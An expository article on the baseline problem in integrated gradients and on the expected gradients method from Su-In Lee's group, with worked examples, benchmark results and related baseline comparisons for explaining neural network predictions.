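# Su-In Lee's work on baselines and expected gradients for explaining deep networks

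## Integrated gradients and the problem of the baseline (2017)

Su-In Lee is a professor of computer science at the University of Washington, where she directs the AI for bioMedical Sciences Lab. The university's Allen School, in *Pushing the field to the next stage* (2025), ranks SHAP, a technique that uses game theory to explain a model's output, among her most pivotal contributions. Two later papers from her group address the narrower question of what a prediction should be compared with in order to explain it. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) laid out the problem for images in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, published in the online journal Distill. Erion, Janizek, Sturmfels and colleagues (2021) proposed an answer and used it in training networks in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors and expected gradients*. Lee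 is the last author of both papers, which start from integrated gradients, a method that three Google researchers published in 2017.

Integrated gradients is a feature attribution method. A neural network takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the results of a patient's blood tests, and returns a score. Feature attribution assigns each input number a share in one prediction: positive if the feature raised the score, negative if it lowered it, and near zero if it made no difference. For an image, one can draw the attributions as a saliency map, a picture with one brightness value per pixel. Researchers can use attributions to check what a network depends on. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, and the attributions fell on what seemed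 to be lesions in the retina. In a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, they found that the word "charles" pushed the prediction towards yes/no.

### Why the gradient at the input fails

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each feature. In a linear model, the slope is the feature's coefficient and fully describes its effect on the output. In a deep network, the slope describes the feature's effect only near the given input. The output may be flat there even for features that matter a great deal, a problem called saturation.

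The 2017 paper uses a one-feature example, $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$, whose output rises with $x$ until it reaches 1 and then stays there. The output is 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 2$, and the single feature must account for the whole difference. But the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, because moving $x$ to 1.9 or 2.1 doesn't change the output. Using the gradient as the explanation would therefore give the feature no importance.

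Real networks behave this way too. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) scaled the brightness of thirty random ImageNet photographs from black up to normal and recorded the probability that the image-recognition network GoogleNet assigned to its top label. The curve flattened for every image, and for most of them it did so at about a fifth of full brightness. They ruled out the final step, which converts scores into probabilities, as the cause, because the scores before that step flattened as well.

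One of their photographs, of a reflex camera, shows how saturation can make an explanation misleading. The network gave the correct label a score of 0.994, yet most of the high-gradient pixels lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the score rose slightly, to 0.997, so the gradient had highlighted parts of the picture that were unnecessary for the prediction. They hypothesized that gradients flatten only after the network has learned a feature, which would make saturation normal in good networks.

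### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated gradients measures the slope in many places instead of one. The user picks a second input, the baseline $x'$, which is supposed to stand for the absence of information; for images the usual choice is a black picture. The method then follows the straight line from the baseline to the input $x$, averages each feature's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that feature has travelled:

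$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $i$ indexes the features and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, as it should be.

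The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ causes most of the problems described below, and it is easy to leave out. Erion and colleagues print the formula without it in their Results section and with it in their Methods section. The Methods version is correct. Without the factor, the attribution in the example would be 1/2 and would no longer match the change in output.

That match is a general property, completeness: the attributions of all features sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. The proof takes two lines. Write $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ for the output at each point of the line. By the chain rule,

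$$\frac{dg}{d\alpha} = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0)$, which is $f(x) - f(x')$, on the left and the sum of the $\mathrm{IG}_i$ on the right. The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is the speed at which feature $i$ moves along the line. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, reach the same result from the gradient theorem for line integrals, which also shows that completeness holds on curved paths. The output needs to be smooth only almost everywhere, a condition that the usual network components meet.

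Completeness rules out the failure under saturation. If the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and their outputs differ, the entire difference must be attributed to that feature. Completeness also puts attributions in the units of the score. In the 2016 paper, a language model predicted "than" after "the shareholders claimed more" with probability 0.531. The gradient for "more" was −0.0009, which is tiny and has the wrong sign. Integrated gradients gave "more" an attribution of 0.661, and the attributions for the four words summed to 0.532.

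No one can compute the integral exactly for a large network, so in practice a program approximates it with a sum. It divides the line into $m$ equal steps, averages the gradients at the end of each step and multiplies by the distance. For $\min(x, 1)$, a single step gives 0 because it uses only the plain gradient at the input, $x = 2$, where the function is flat. Five steps give 0.8 and twenty-five give 0.96. Users can choose the number of steps using completeness. The outputs $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ take little computation, so users can compare their difference, here 1, with the sum of the attributions and add steps if the gap is too wide. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the gap within 5 per cent, though their translation network needed 100 to 1,000. The check covers only the total, so errors in separate features can cancel out. Completeness also holds for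 any baseline, so passing the check is no evidence that the baseline was sensible.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

The integrated gradients formula is older than deep learning. In game theory, the Shapley value divides a group's gains among its members according to how much each adds on joining, averaged over all the orders in which they could join. The Aumann–Shapley value, from 1974, extends the idea to quantities that vary continuously, and economists have used it to divide the cost of a shared project among participants according to how much each demands. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show that the Aumann–Shapley formula for each participant's charge matches the integrated gradients formula symbol for symbol.

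In the cost-sharing problem, the baseline is always zero because a participant who demands nothing has no part in the project. Similarly, a coalitional game has a value whether or not a given player joins the coalition. This does not carry over to most networks, which have no way to leave a feature out. Every input needs a number, and zero is itself a value, such as black in an image or a reading in a blood test. Sturmfels and colleagues discuss this problem as "missingness". SHAP has the same problem, since the Shapley value requires the model's output with some features absent.

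Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proved that, among methods that add up gradients along a path, only the straight-line path always gives equal credit to features with identical roles and identical values. This result determines the path from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, but the axioms behind integrated gradients do not determine which baseline to use.

A medical example from the Distill article shows how badly a default baseline can go wrong. Suppose a model of patients' risk has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and it predicts a high risk for a patient whose blood sugar is 0, a fatal level. Integrated gradients with the usual all-zeros baseline will give blood sugar no importance, because $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and the integral is multiplied by zero. Other patients' explanations suffer too, since a healthy reading would be credited with a large fall in risk because it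 is compared with a fatal one. Rescaling the data so that zero represents the average patient only moves the problem to average readings, which then never get any credit, however much the model depends on them.

In images the blind spot is a colour. With a black baseline, black pixels get an attribution of exactly zero even where they make up the object, and the Distill article has a photograph of a killer whale whose black parts stay dark in the saliency map. Two pixels are enough to see why. Let brightness run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let

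$$f(x_1, x_2) = (1 - x_1)\, x_2$$

so that the output is highest when the left pixel is dark and the right one bright, a crude detector of black-and-white objects. The input is $(0, 1)$, a perfect specimen, with output 1.

With a black baseline, $(0, 0)$, only the right pixel changes along the path. Its gradient is $1 - x_1 = 1$ throughout, so the attributions are $(0, 1)$. With a white baseline, $(1, 1)$, only the left pixel changes. Its gradient is $-x_2 = -1$ and it changes by $-1$, so the attributions are $(1, 0)$. Changing only the baseline therefore moves all the credit from the right pixel to the left. Completeness holds both times, since the output is 0 at either baseline and the attributions sum to 1. On the black path, the left pixel's gradient averages $-1/2$, meaning that brightening it would lower the score. The pixel still gets no attribution, because this average is multiplied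 by the pixel's change from the baseline, which is zero.

### The defence of an uninformative baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues had criteria for choosing a baseline. They argued that people assign blame to a cause by imagining its absence, and that the baseline represents this absence for a network. The network should give the baseline a score near zero, but they considered this insufficient. For example, one could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that the network gives it a near-zero score for "elephant". If this photograph were the baseline for explaining an image of an elephant, the attributions would partly reflect the altered microscope. They therefore wanted the baseline to also convey "a complete absence of signal", so that the attributions describe only the input.

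On this view, features that match the baseline are meant to receive zero credit. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the three researchers who introduced integrated gradients, made this explicit a year later in *A Note about* (2018), where they wrote that such features are guaranteed to receive none. Sturmfels and colleagues grant that it would be strange for a method to highlight missing features as important.

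The principle is sound, but it holds only if the baseline value means "missing". For the detector above, black does not mean that, because darkness on the left is half of the evidence. The 2017 criteria also do not decide between the two baselines, since a plain white image is as empty of objects as a plain black one and scores just as low. According to the paper, an image of random noise would serve as well as black, and black is preferable because the resulting saliency maps may show edges more cleanly, which concerns only how the maps look. The case is better for text, where the paper's baseline replaces each word's numerical representation with zeros. Training tends to shrink the representations of unimportant words, so zero arguably means "unimportant" there.

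In their 2018 note, Sundararajan and Taly answered critics who had replaced a digit-recognition network's learned weights with random ones and found that the integrated gradients hardly changed. The rank correlation was near 1 when the critics ignored the signs of the attributions. Sundararajan and Taly traced much of this to the black baseline. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical handwritten digit are black, and with this baseline they get zero attribution from any network, trained or random. Among the remaining pixels the correlation fell to about 0.4. This is a fair reply to the critics, but it also means that integrated gradients with a black baseline can't show whether the black pixels matter to the network. Empty parts of a digit can matter, since, as Erion and colleagues point out, the gap at the top of a 4 distinguishes it from a 9.

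*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) raises a separate objection to the all-black baseline. An all-black image is a statistical outlier for most trained networks, so the explanation compares the input with something quite unlike the data. The paper also suggests that there may be no single baseline that suits every input and stays close to the data.

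Sarpong and Commey take a more relaxed view. Their example is $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, where the baseline $(0, 0)$ gives attributions of $(1/2, 1/2)$ and the baseline $(1, 0)$ gives $(0, 1)$. They call both valid, as answers to different comparison questions. That seems mathematically right, and it would be enough for an analyst with a particular comparison in mind. But a doctor who wants to know why a model rates a patient as high-risk usually has no single reference patient, and Lee's group turned to averaging over many baselines for such cases.

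## Expected gradients: averaging over the training data (from 2019)

In June 2019, Lee's group posted the preprint *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019), which replaced the single baseline with an entire dataset. Its method, called expected gradients, computes integrated gradients using each training example as a baseline and averages the results. It treats a feature whose value is unknown as one that could have any of the values found in the data, so no single value has to represent "missing".

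Written out, the attribution is a double integral:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \int \left( (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha \right) p_D(x')\, dx'$$

The part in large brackets is the integrated gradients formula for one baseline $x'$. The outer integral averages it over the baseline distribution $D$, weighting each baseline by $p_D(x')$. Computing this directly would be very slow, because with 50,000 training examples and 50 steps along each line, a single explanation would need 2.5 million gradients.

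The preprint gets round this by rewriting the formula. An integral weighted by a probability density is an expectation, and the integral over $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is an expectation too, over a number drawn uniformly from that interval. The two merge into one:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)} \left[ (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \right]$$

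A program can estimate an expectation by sampling. It draws a baseline $x'$ at random from the training data and a random $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. It then computes the gradient at the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from $x'$ to $x$ and multiplies each feature's gradient by $x_i - x'_i$. It repeats this $k$ times, with a new baseline and $\alpha$ each time, and averages the results. Each draw requires one gradient computation, however large the training set is.

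The two-pixel detector, $f(x_1, x_2) = (1 - x_1)\,x_2$ with input $(0, 1)$, shows the effect. A black baseline gave all the credit to the right pixel and a white one gave it all to the left. Suppose that $D$ consists of the four possible black-and-white pictures, all equally likely:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Left pixel | Right pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
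| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Both pixels now get equal credit. Completeness holds on average, because the attributions sum to 0.75, which is the output at the input (1) minus the average output over the baselines (0.25). The contributions from a single draw need not sum to 0.75. If the program draws $x' = (1, 0)$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, it evaluates the gradients at $(0.7, 0.3)$, where they are $-0.3$ and $0.3$. The pixels' distances from the baseline are $-1$ and $1$, so the draw contributes $(0.3, 0.3)$, which sums to 0.6.

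Erion and colleagues explained a pretrained image classifier's predictions on real photographs, using 200 samples for each prediction. Expected gradients highlighted black parts of objects that integrated gradients did not. The method still has a small limitation, because it assigns exactly zero attribution to any pixel that is black in the input and in every training image, as corner pixels usually are in images of handwritten digits.

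### Which comparison the average makes

By default, $D$ gives equal weight to every example in the training set. The attributions then explain why the output for this input differs from the average output across the data.

Expected gradients deals with the problem of average blood sugar. Suppose a model adds up separate contributions from each feature, and blood sugar's contribution is a U-shaped curve, high at both extremes. If the baseline is the average patient, integrated gradients gives an average reading no credit. Expected gradients gives it the height of the curve at that reading minus the curve's average height over all patients. The result is negative, which is correct because a normal reading keeps the predicted risk down. If the curve were a straight line, an average reading would still get zero, but this would be correct because the reading would leave the risk at its average.

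The choice of $D$ determines what an input is compared with, and Erion and colleagues give two examples in the 2021 paper. To learn why a network reads a digit as a seven and not a one, a user can draw the baselines only from images of ones. When a model rates an 80-year-old's risk of death, a comparison with patients of all ages will tend to rank age and factors associated with it highest, while a comparison with other 80-year-olds would show what is unusual about this patient. The paper describes these options but doesn't test them, and its experiments use the whole training set. If $D$ has only one member, expected gradients reduces to integrated gradients, computed with random steps instead of evenly spaced ones.

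The paper presents the method as avoiding an arbitrary choice of baseline. That seems too strong, since the user still has to choose $D$. If two hospitals used the same model on the same patient, but one drew its baselines from an intensive care unit and the other from routine check-ups, they would get different attributions. Still, a dataset is easier to defend as a reference than a black image, and the user can describe the comparison in words.

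### The other axioms

Erion and colleagues claim four more properties besides completeness:

- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however differently their builders wired them. This holds because gradients depend only on the function that the network computes.
- Sensitivity: a feature that the model ignores gets zero, since its gradient is zero everywhere.
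- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two smaller models, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: two features with interchangeable roles and identical values get identical attributions.

The first three follow directly from the formula. Symmetry holds only if $D$ is also symmetric in the two features being compared, a condition the paper leaves out. For example, if $f = x_1 + x_2$, the input is $(1, 1)$, and the first feature averages 0.2 in the training data and the second 0.8, expected gradients gives them attributions of 0.8 and 0.2, although their roles and values are identical. The unequal result is arguably sensible, because a value of 1 is more unusual for the first feature, but it violates the axiom.

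### The synthetic benchmark

The 2021 paper also tests whether expected gradients finds the features that a model relies on. It uses artificial data with 60 features, each following a bell curve centred on zero, and a target that is a linear function of the features. Some of the features are in groups of three with a correlation of 0.99. The researchers trained a model on 900 examples and tested the explanations on 100 more. They ranked the features with each attribution method, then masked the top-ranked ones by replacing them with their average values.

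"Remove positive" and "remove negative" measure how much the output changes after removing the features with the largest positive or negative attributions, respectively. "Remove absolute" measures how much the model's error grows after removing the features with the largest attributions of either sign. Higher scores are better on all three measures, as are shorter convergence times.

| Measure | Expected gradients | Integrated gradients | Gradients | Random ranking |
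|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove positive | 3.612 | 3.539 | 0.035 | −0.053 |
| Remove negative | 3.759 | 3.687 | 0.110 | 0.034 |
| Remove absolute | 0.897 | 0.872 | 0.729 | 0.400 |
| Convergence time | 0.150 | 0.989 | 0.250 | – |

Expected gradients outperforms integrated gradients by only 2 to 3 per cent on each quality measure. Convergence time measures how quickly a model stopped relying on one of two correlated features when the attributions were used as a penalty in training, not how quickly a single explanation converges.

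The paper reports that expected gradients beat the next best method across 18 metrics (P = 7.2 × 10⁻⁵). The table shows three of these metrics, and a later revision of the preprint lists all 18. Expected gradients won on 17 and lost on one, by 0.919 to 0.920. The P-value is the chance of getting at least 17 heads in 18 tosses of a fair coin. It overstates the evidence because it treats the metrics as independent, though they share the same data. It also doesn't account for the size of each win.

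Expected gradients also led when the benchmark replaced removed features with values resampled from the data or inferred from the other features. Its lead was therefore not limited to masking with averages, which might seem to favour a method that compares inputs with the whole dataset. The widest relative gap, 0.880 against 0.822, came from inferred values.

A more serious limitation is that the choice of baseline makes little difference on these data. In a linear model, expected gradients attributes to each feature its coefficient times its distance from the mean, while integrated gradients with an all-zeros baseline attributes the coefficient times the feature's value. The two are the same when every mean is zero. On a second dataset, without the correlated groups, Erion and colleagues found that expected gradients did better on 16 metrics and tied to three decimal places on the other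 two. Neither dataset resembles the photographs and medical records where the choice of baseline causes the most problems.

### Slow convergence

For a single explanation, random sampling is less efficient than taking evenly spaced steps along one line. In the earlier example of $\min(x, 1)$, going from five steps to twenty-five cut the error of integrated gradients from 0.2 to 0.04. The error of random sampling shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so the same fivefold reduction would take 25 times as many draws.

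In the two-pixel example, the left pixel's attribution is 0.375, and single draws scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.44. Averaging 200 draws reduces the typical error to about 0.03. Nearly nine tenths of the variance comes from the baselines and the rest from $\alpha$, which is why the method takes a new baseline for every gradient. With the same 200 gradients split across ten random baselines, twenty steps each, the typical error would be about 0.13.

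Erion and colleagues checked convergence on their synthetic data by comparing small samples with a run of 1,000 baselines. The attributions had settled after 100 to 200 baselines, which is within the range of 20 to 300 steps that integrated gradients usually needs. The extra computation may therefore be modest, at least for data with 60 features. Photographs have many thousands of pixels and differ from one another far more, so 200 baselines may well leave visible noise in their attributions.

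### Equal weights and baselines from the same class

Expected gradients gives every baseline equal weight. In *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object that some baselines give informative explanations for a given image while others mostly add noise. Their method computes integrated gradients from each baseline, then estimates how many of the top-ranked pixels must be masked to halve the network's score. Baselines that require fewer masked pixels get more weight.

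They compared the two weightings on seven image networks. A deletion score, which measures the network's confidence as the top-ranked pixels are removed, improved by 27.31 per cent on average. Overlap with human outlines of the object improved by 11.89 per cent. Each image took about 3.45 seconds instead of 0.60, or 5.7 times as long.

These results are weak evidence about expected gradients in its default form, because the version tested averaged over six artificial baselines rather than training images: a black image, a white one, two plain colours taken from the photograph itself, and two images of random noise. Some of those plausibly deserve less weight, but it is unclear whether the same is true of some training images. The deletion result is also partly built in, because baselines get more weight if they do well on a very similar test. The overlap result is more independent, though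 a network may rely on things outside the object's outline. The weights also differ from one image to the next, so each image is compared with a different average output, and two patients' attributions would no longer have a common reference point.

Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025) describe another problem in *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, based on their work with microscope slides of tumours. If both the slide and the baseline contain a tumour, comparing them reveals little about why the network detects one. In the two-pixel example, the baseline $(0, 1)$ is identical to the input, so it contributes zero to the average. Without it, the attributions would rise from 0.375 to 0.5 each. Including it changes only the size of the attributions in this example, but in real data a baseline from the same class can also add differences unrelated to the class.

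Vu and colleagues therefore draw baselines only from the opposite class. Expected gradients can do the same through the choice of $D$, as when a seven is compared with ones. Their method also explains the squared distance between the network's outputs for the input and the baseline, rather than the score itself. The test on breast cancer slides starts with tissue from the opposite class, swaps in the slide's own patches in order of importance, and tracks how soon the classifier gives the right answer. With one of two classifiers, their method scored 0.950, against 0.891 for both expected and integrated gradients. With the other, the scores were 0.965 and 0.962.

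All the path-based methods in that test used the same opposite-class baselines, so the gains come from the squared distance, and the objection about same-class baselines remains untested. With squaring, the attributions sum to a distance, which is never negative, so the total no longer shows whether the features together raised or lowered the tumour score.

### What attributions cannot settle

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; journal version 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a limit that no choice of $D$ can remove. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. "Linear" means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Expected gradients meets both conditions, and the paper's formula for integrated gradients already averages over a distribution of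 baselines.

The theorem concerns a user who sees only the attributions and wants to know how the model behaves close to the input $x$. It covers two practical questions:

- Would raising this feature a little raise the output or lower it? A rejected loan applicant might ask this about a credit score.
- Does the output respond to small changes in this feature at all? An auditor might ask this about a watermark on an X-ray.

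For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no rule for answering these questions from the attributions is reliably better than guessing. Raising a feature with a positive attribution may not raise the output, and the output may still depend on a feature whose attribution is zero.

Even with one feature, an attribution doesn't show whether the output rises or falls near $x$. The functions $x/2$, $\min(x, 1)$ and $\min(x, 3 - x)$ are all 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 2$, so with a baseline of 0, completeness requires an attribution of 1 for each. Yet at $x = 2$ the first function is rising, the second is flat and the third is falling. Using more baselines doesn't help. With one feature, expected gradients equals the output at $x$ minus the average output over the baselines, and a function can rise or fall near $x$ without changing its value there or at any training example.

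"Guessing" refers to the worst case over all models in a flexible class, and training doesn't produce models at random, so an attribution may be a better guide in practice than the theorem suggests. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets, and they point to a clinical-trial study that treated near-zero Shapley values as proof that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. They propose testing the model directly by changing the feature many times and recording the output. The theorem doesn't undermine the original purpose of expected gradients, because explaining a difference from the average output is a different task from predicting the effect of a small change.

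### Software and language models

The SHAP package provides expected gradients as GradientExplainer, and Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, provides it as GradientShap.

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) at Stanford also applied the method to the internal components of language models, rather than their inputs. These components include attention heads, which pass information between positions in the text. The researchers compared each prompt with one that calls for a different answer, such as the same sum with other numbers, instead of with training examples. To score a component, they took the difference between its activations on the two prompts, multiplied it by the gradient at a random point between them, and averaged the results over many pairs.

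This keeps the sampling from the 2019 method but drops the averaging over baselines for each input. With one fixed partner per prompt, the formula's expected value equals integrated gradients, but estimating it takes one backward pass through the network per pair instead of 5 to 30. The random error matters less here because the researchers want one ranking of components for a whole task, and the error averages out over the pairs.

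Arora and colleagues tested the rankings on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has 12 combinations of task and model. They left the top-ranked components alone, replaced the activations of all the others with those from the partner prompt, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer survived. They count expected gradients among the strong existing methods, whose rankings resembled those from their own method. The rankings from weaker gradient methods differed mainly on the multilayer perceptron blocks, which process each position separately. Their own method, which learns the ranking by training on the task, did significantly better than every method they compared it with, including expected gradients.

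## The Distill comparison of baselines (from 2020)

In January 2020, seven months after the expected gradients preprint, *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compared baselines drawn from training examples with five alternatives. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee ran the comparison on Inception V4, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories with more than 80 per cent accuracy. Each explanation used 500 gradients. To draw a saliency map, they summed each pixel's attributions over the colour channels and took the absolute value, so the maps show how much a pixel mattered but not in which direction. They also capped the values at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels would otherwise make the rest of the map dark.

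### Six kinds of baseline

A constant colour, usually black, is the standard choice. It assumes that this colour means "missing", which leaves integrated gradients blind to it.

The maximum distance baseline removes this blind spot because every pixel differs from its baseline. It is the valid image that differs most from the input, so every colour value below the middle of the range becomes the maximum and every value above it becomes the minimum. But the result is a harsh negative of the photograph that still shows the object's outline, so it hardly represents an absence of information.

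A heavily blurred copy of the input is closer to what people mean by missing information. Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi had used blurring in 2017 to represent deleted parts of an image. But blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, so a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes and gets little credit. The attributions therefore favour edges and fine texture, and the middle of a large black patch would get almost as little credit as with a black baseline.

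A uniform noise baseline gives each pixel a random value from the valid range, regardless of the image's content. Some of these values happen to be close to the input's, and those pixels get almost no attribution. This leaves specks in the attribution map that come from the random values rather than the network.

The Gaussian baseline adds random noise to the input, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ that the user sets, and keeps the result within the valid range. As $\sigma$ grows, the baseline approaches uniform noise. Baseline values close to the input's are a problem here too, because small changes are the most likely under a Gaussian distribution.

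Averaging over many draws removes the specks. It suits random baselines better than constant ones, for which the user would have to decide which colours to include. Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether this only postpones the problem, since the user still has to choose a distribution. They suggest the training data. Both kinds of noise treat pixels as independent, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. Supervised learning already assumes that training and test images come from the same distribution, so it seems natural to use that distribution for unknown pixels too. This is a good argument that training images are realistic, but it doesn't establish that a user wants to compare against a typical image.

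### The link to SmoothGrad

The Gaussian baseline connects expected gradients with SmoothGrad, an older technique for cleaning up saliency maps. SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise to an image, computes the gradient, repeats this with fresh noise and averages the results.

To see the connection, write the baseline as $x' = x + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the noise. The point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to the input is then

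$$x' + \alpha (x - x') = x + \varepsilon - \alpha \varepsilon = x + (1 - \alpha)\,\varepsilon$$

and the factor $x - x'$ is $-\varepsilon$. Expected gradients becomes

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon, \alpha}\left[ -\varepsilon_i\, \frac{\partial f\big(x + (1 - \alpha)\varepsilon\big)}{\partial x_i} \right]$$

The formula printed in the article lacks the minus sign. This would reverse every attribution, but it makes no difference to the maps, which show absolute values. The variant of SmoothGrad that multiplies gradients by the input is

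$$\mathrm{SG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[ (x_i + \varepsilon_i)\, \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon)}{\partial x_i} \right]$$

SmoothGrad and expected gradients both average gradients over noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad always uses the full noise, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0$, while expected gradients also samples points closer to the input. SmoothGrad multiplies the gradients by the noisy image, while expected gradients multiplies them only by the noise.

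The two methods use different multipliers, which matters a great deal, although Sturmfels and colleagues call the methods quite similar. In a linear model, SmoothGrad gives each feature an attribution equal to its coefficient times its value. Expected gradients instead multiplies the coefficient by the difference between the feature's value and the average baseline. Gaussian baselines average to the input, so every attribution is zero (leaving aside the limits on valid pixel values). With 500 draws, some sampling noise would remain, and it would be larger for features with larger coefficients. A map of absolute values could therefore look sensible even though the true attributions were all zero.

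The article uses the connection to suggest why SmoothGrad's maps look smooth. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are largely redundant, so a network may rely on a single pixel from a group of similar ones. Independent noise makes the pixels in a group less alike, so each has to count separately and credit spreads more evenly over the object. This explanation is plausible, but the article offers it as a conjecture and doesn't test it.

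### Removing the most important pixels

The training-data, Gaussian and blurred baselines all gave reasonable-looking maps for the four photographs in the article. For a broader comparison, the researchers explained the network's predictions for 1,000 photographs it had classified correctly and ran ablation tests. They set $\sigma$ to 20 for blurring and 1 for Gaussian noise, choices they describe as somewhat arbitrary.

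In one type of test, the researchers replaced a growing share of the top-ranked pixels with either the mean or a blurred version of the image, and tracked the network's score for the correct category. A better ranking should make the score fall faster. The training-data and uniform baselines beat most of the others. The blurred baseline did equally well when pixels were removed by blurring, which suggests that a baseline may have an advantage when the test represents missing pixels in the same way. The researchers ask whether uniform noise would gain similarly from a test that fills in noise, but leave that experiment to others.

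Single pixels are easy to guess from their neighbours, so a second type of test removed a whole box centred on the saliency map's centre of mass. In this test, all the baselines performed about equally and only slightly better than a map of random noise, probably because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. The centre of mass of random noise is also near the middle, so even a meaningless map leads to the subject being removed.

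The comparison also used 500 gradients for every baseline, although a constant baseline needs fewer to converge than a distribution does. This may have put the distributions at a disadvantage, and the article recommends that later comparisons vary the number of samples.

### Why a convincing map can be wrong

The researchers distrusted judging maps by eye and built an example to show why. They altered MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, by setting the brightness of the top left corner to $255 \times y/9$, where $y$ is the digit. The corner is black for a 0, dark grey (85) for a 3 and white for a 9. A network trained on these images got more than 99 per cent right, and the researchers confirmed that it relied heavily on the corner patch by removing it from the test images.

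An edge detector followed by some smoothing produces a neat outline of the digit without using the network. Expected gradients highlights the corner. Most people would prefer the outline because it matches how they recognise digits, but it is wrong here because this network uses the corner. The example also favours a baseline distribution over a black image, since the corner is black for a 0 and integrated gradients with a black baseline would give it no attribution.

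Sturmfels and colleagues used a second altered version of MNIST to challenge a popular check on attribution methods. The check compares a method's maps for a trained network with its maps for one with random weights. If the maps look alike, the method supposedly ignores what the network has learned. The researchers scattered noise across each image and used its brightness to encode the digit. Expected gradients then gave similar-looking maps for a random network and for one with over 99 per cent accuracy. The similarity did not indicate a fault, because the useful information was spread over the whole image. Sturmfels and colleagues still consider the check informative, and it would normally use unaltered data.

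Ablation tests have a different weakness. Replacing thousands of pixels produces an image unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is strange rather than because important pixels are gone. Sturmfels and colleagues take this objection seriously, but they point out that it also applies to path methods. A point halfway between a photograph of a goldfinch and a training photograph of something else is a double exposure, which the network has probably never seen.

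To get around this problem, Sara Hooker, another of the article's reviewers, and her colleagues had proposed removing the top-ranked pixels from the training images too, training a new network on the altered images and measuring how much accuracy falls. The new network has then been trained on images with gaps. But this approach takes a lot of computation, and correlated features can make its results misleading. Suppose two features are near-duplicates and a network uses only the first. An accurate attribution gives the first feature all the credit. When that feature is removed, the new network learns to use the second, so accuracy hardly changes and the attribution looks wrong.

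The article ends without naming a best baseline. Each baseline reflects an assumption about what missing information looks like, and there is no record of the network's true reasoning to check the resulting explanations against.

### True to the model or true to the data

The near-duplicates example raises the question of whether a feature the model ignores should ever get credit. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020), a paper on Shapley values with Lee as last author, argues that the answer depends on the purpose of the explanation.

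Take the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ and the input $(1, 1)$, and suppose that both features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and follow a bell curve. The Shapley value requires the expected output for someone who knows only $x_2$, and there are two ways to work it out:

- The interventional approach draws $x_1$ from the data regardless of $x_2$. The expected output is 0, and the attributions are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.
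- The observational approach uses $x_2$ to predict $x_1$. The expected output is 0.9, and the attributions are 0.55 and 0.45.

The interventional result is true to the model, which never uses $x_2$, while the observational result is true to the data, in which $x_2$ carries nearly the same information. For linear models, expected gradients gives the same attributions as interventional Shapley values, so it is also true to the model.

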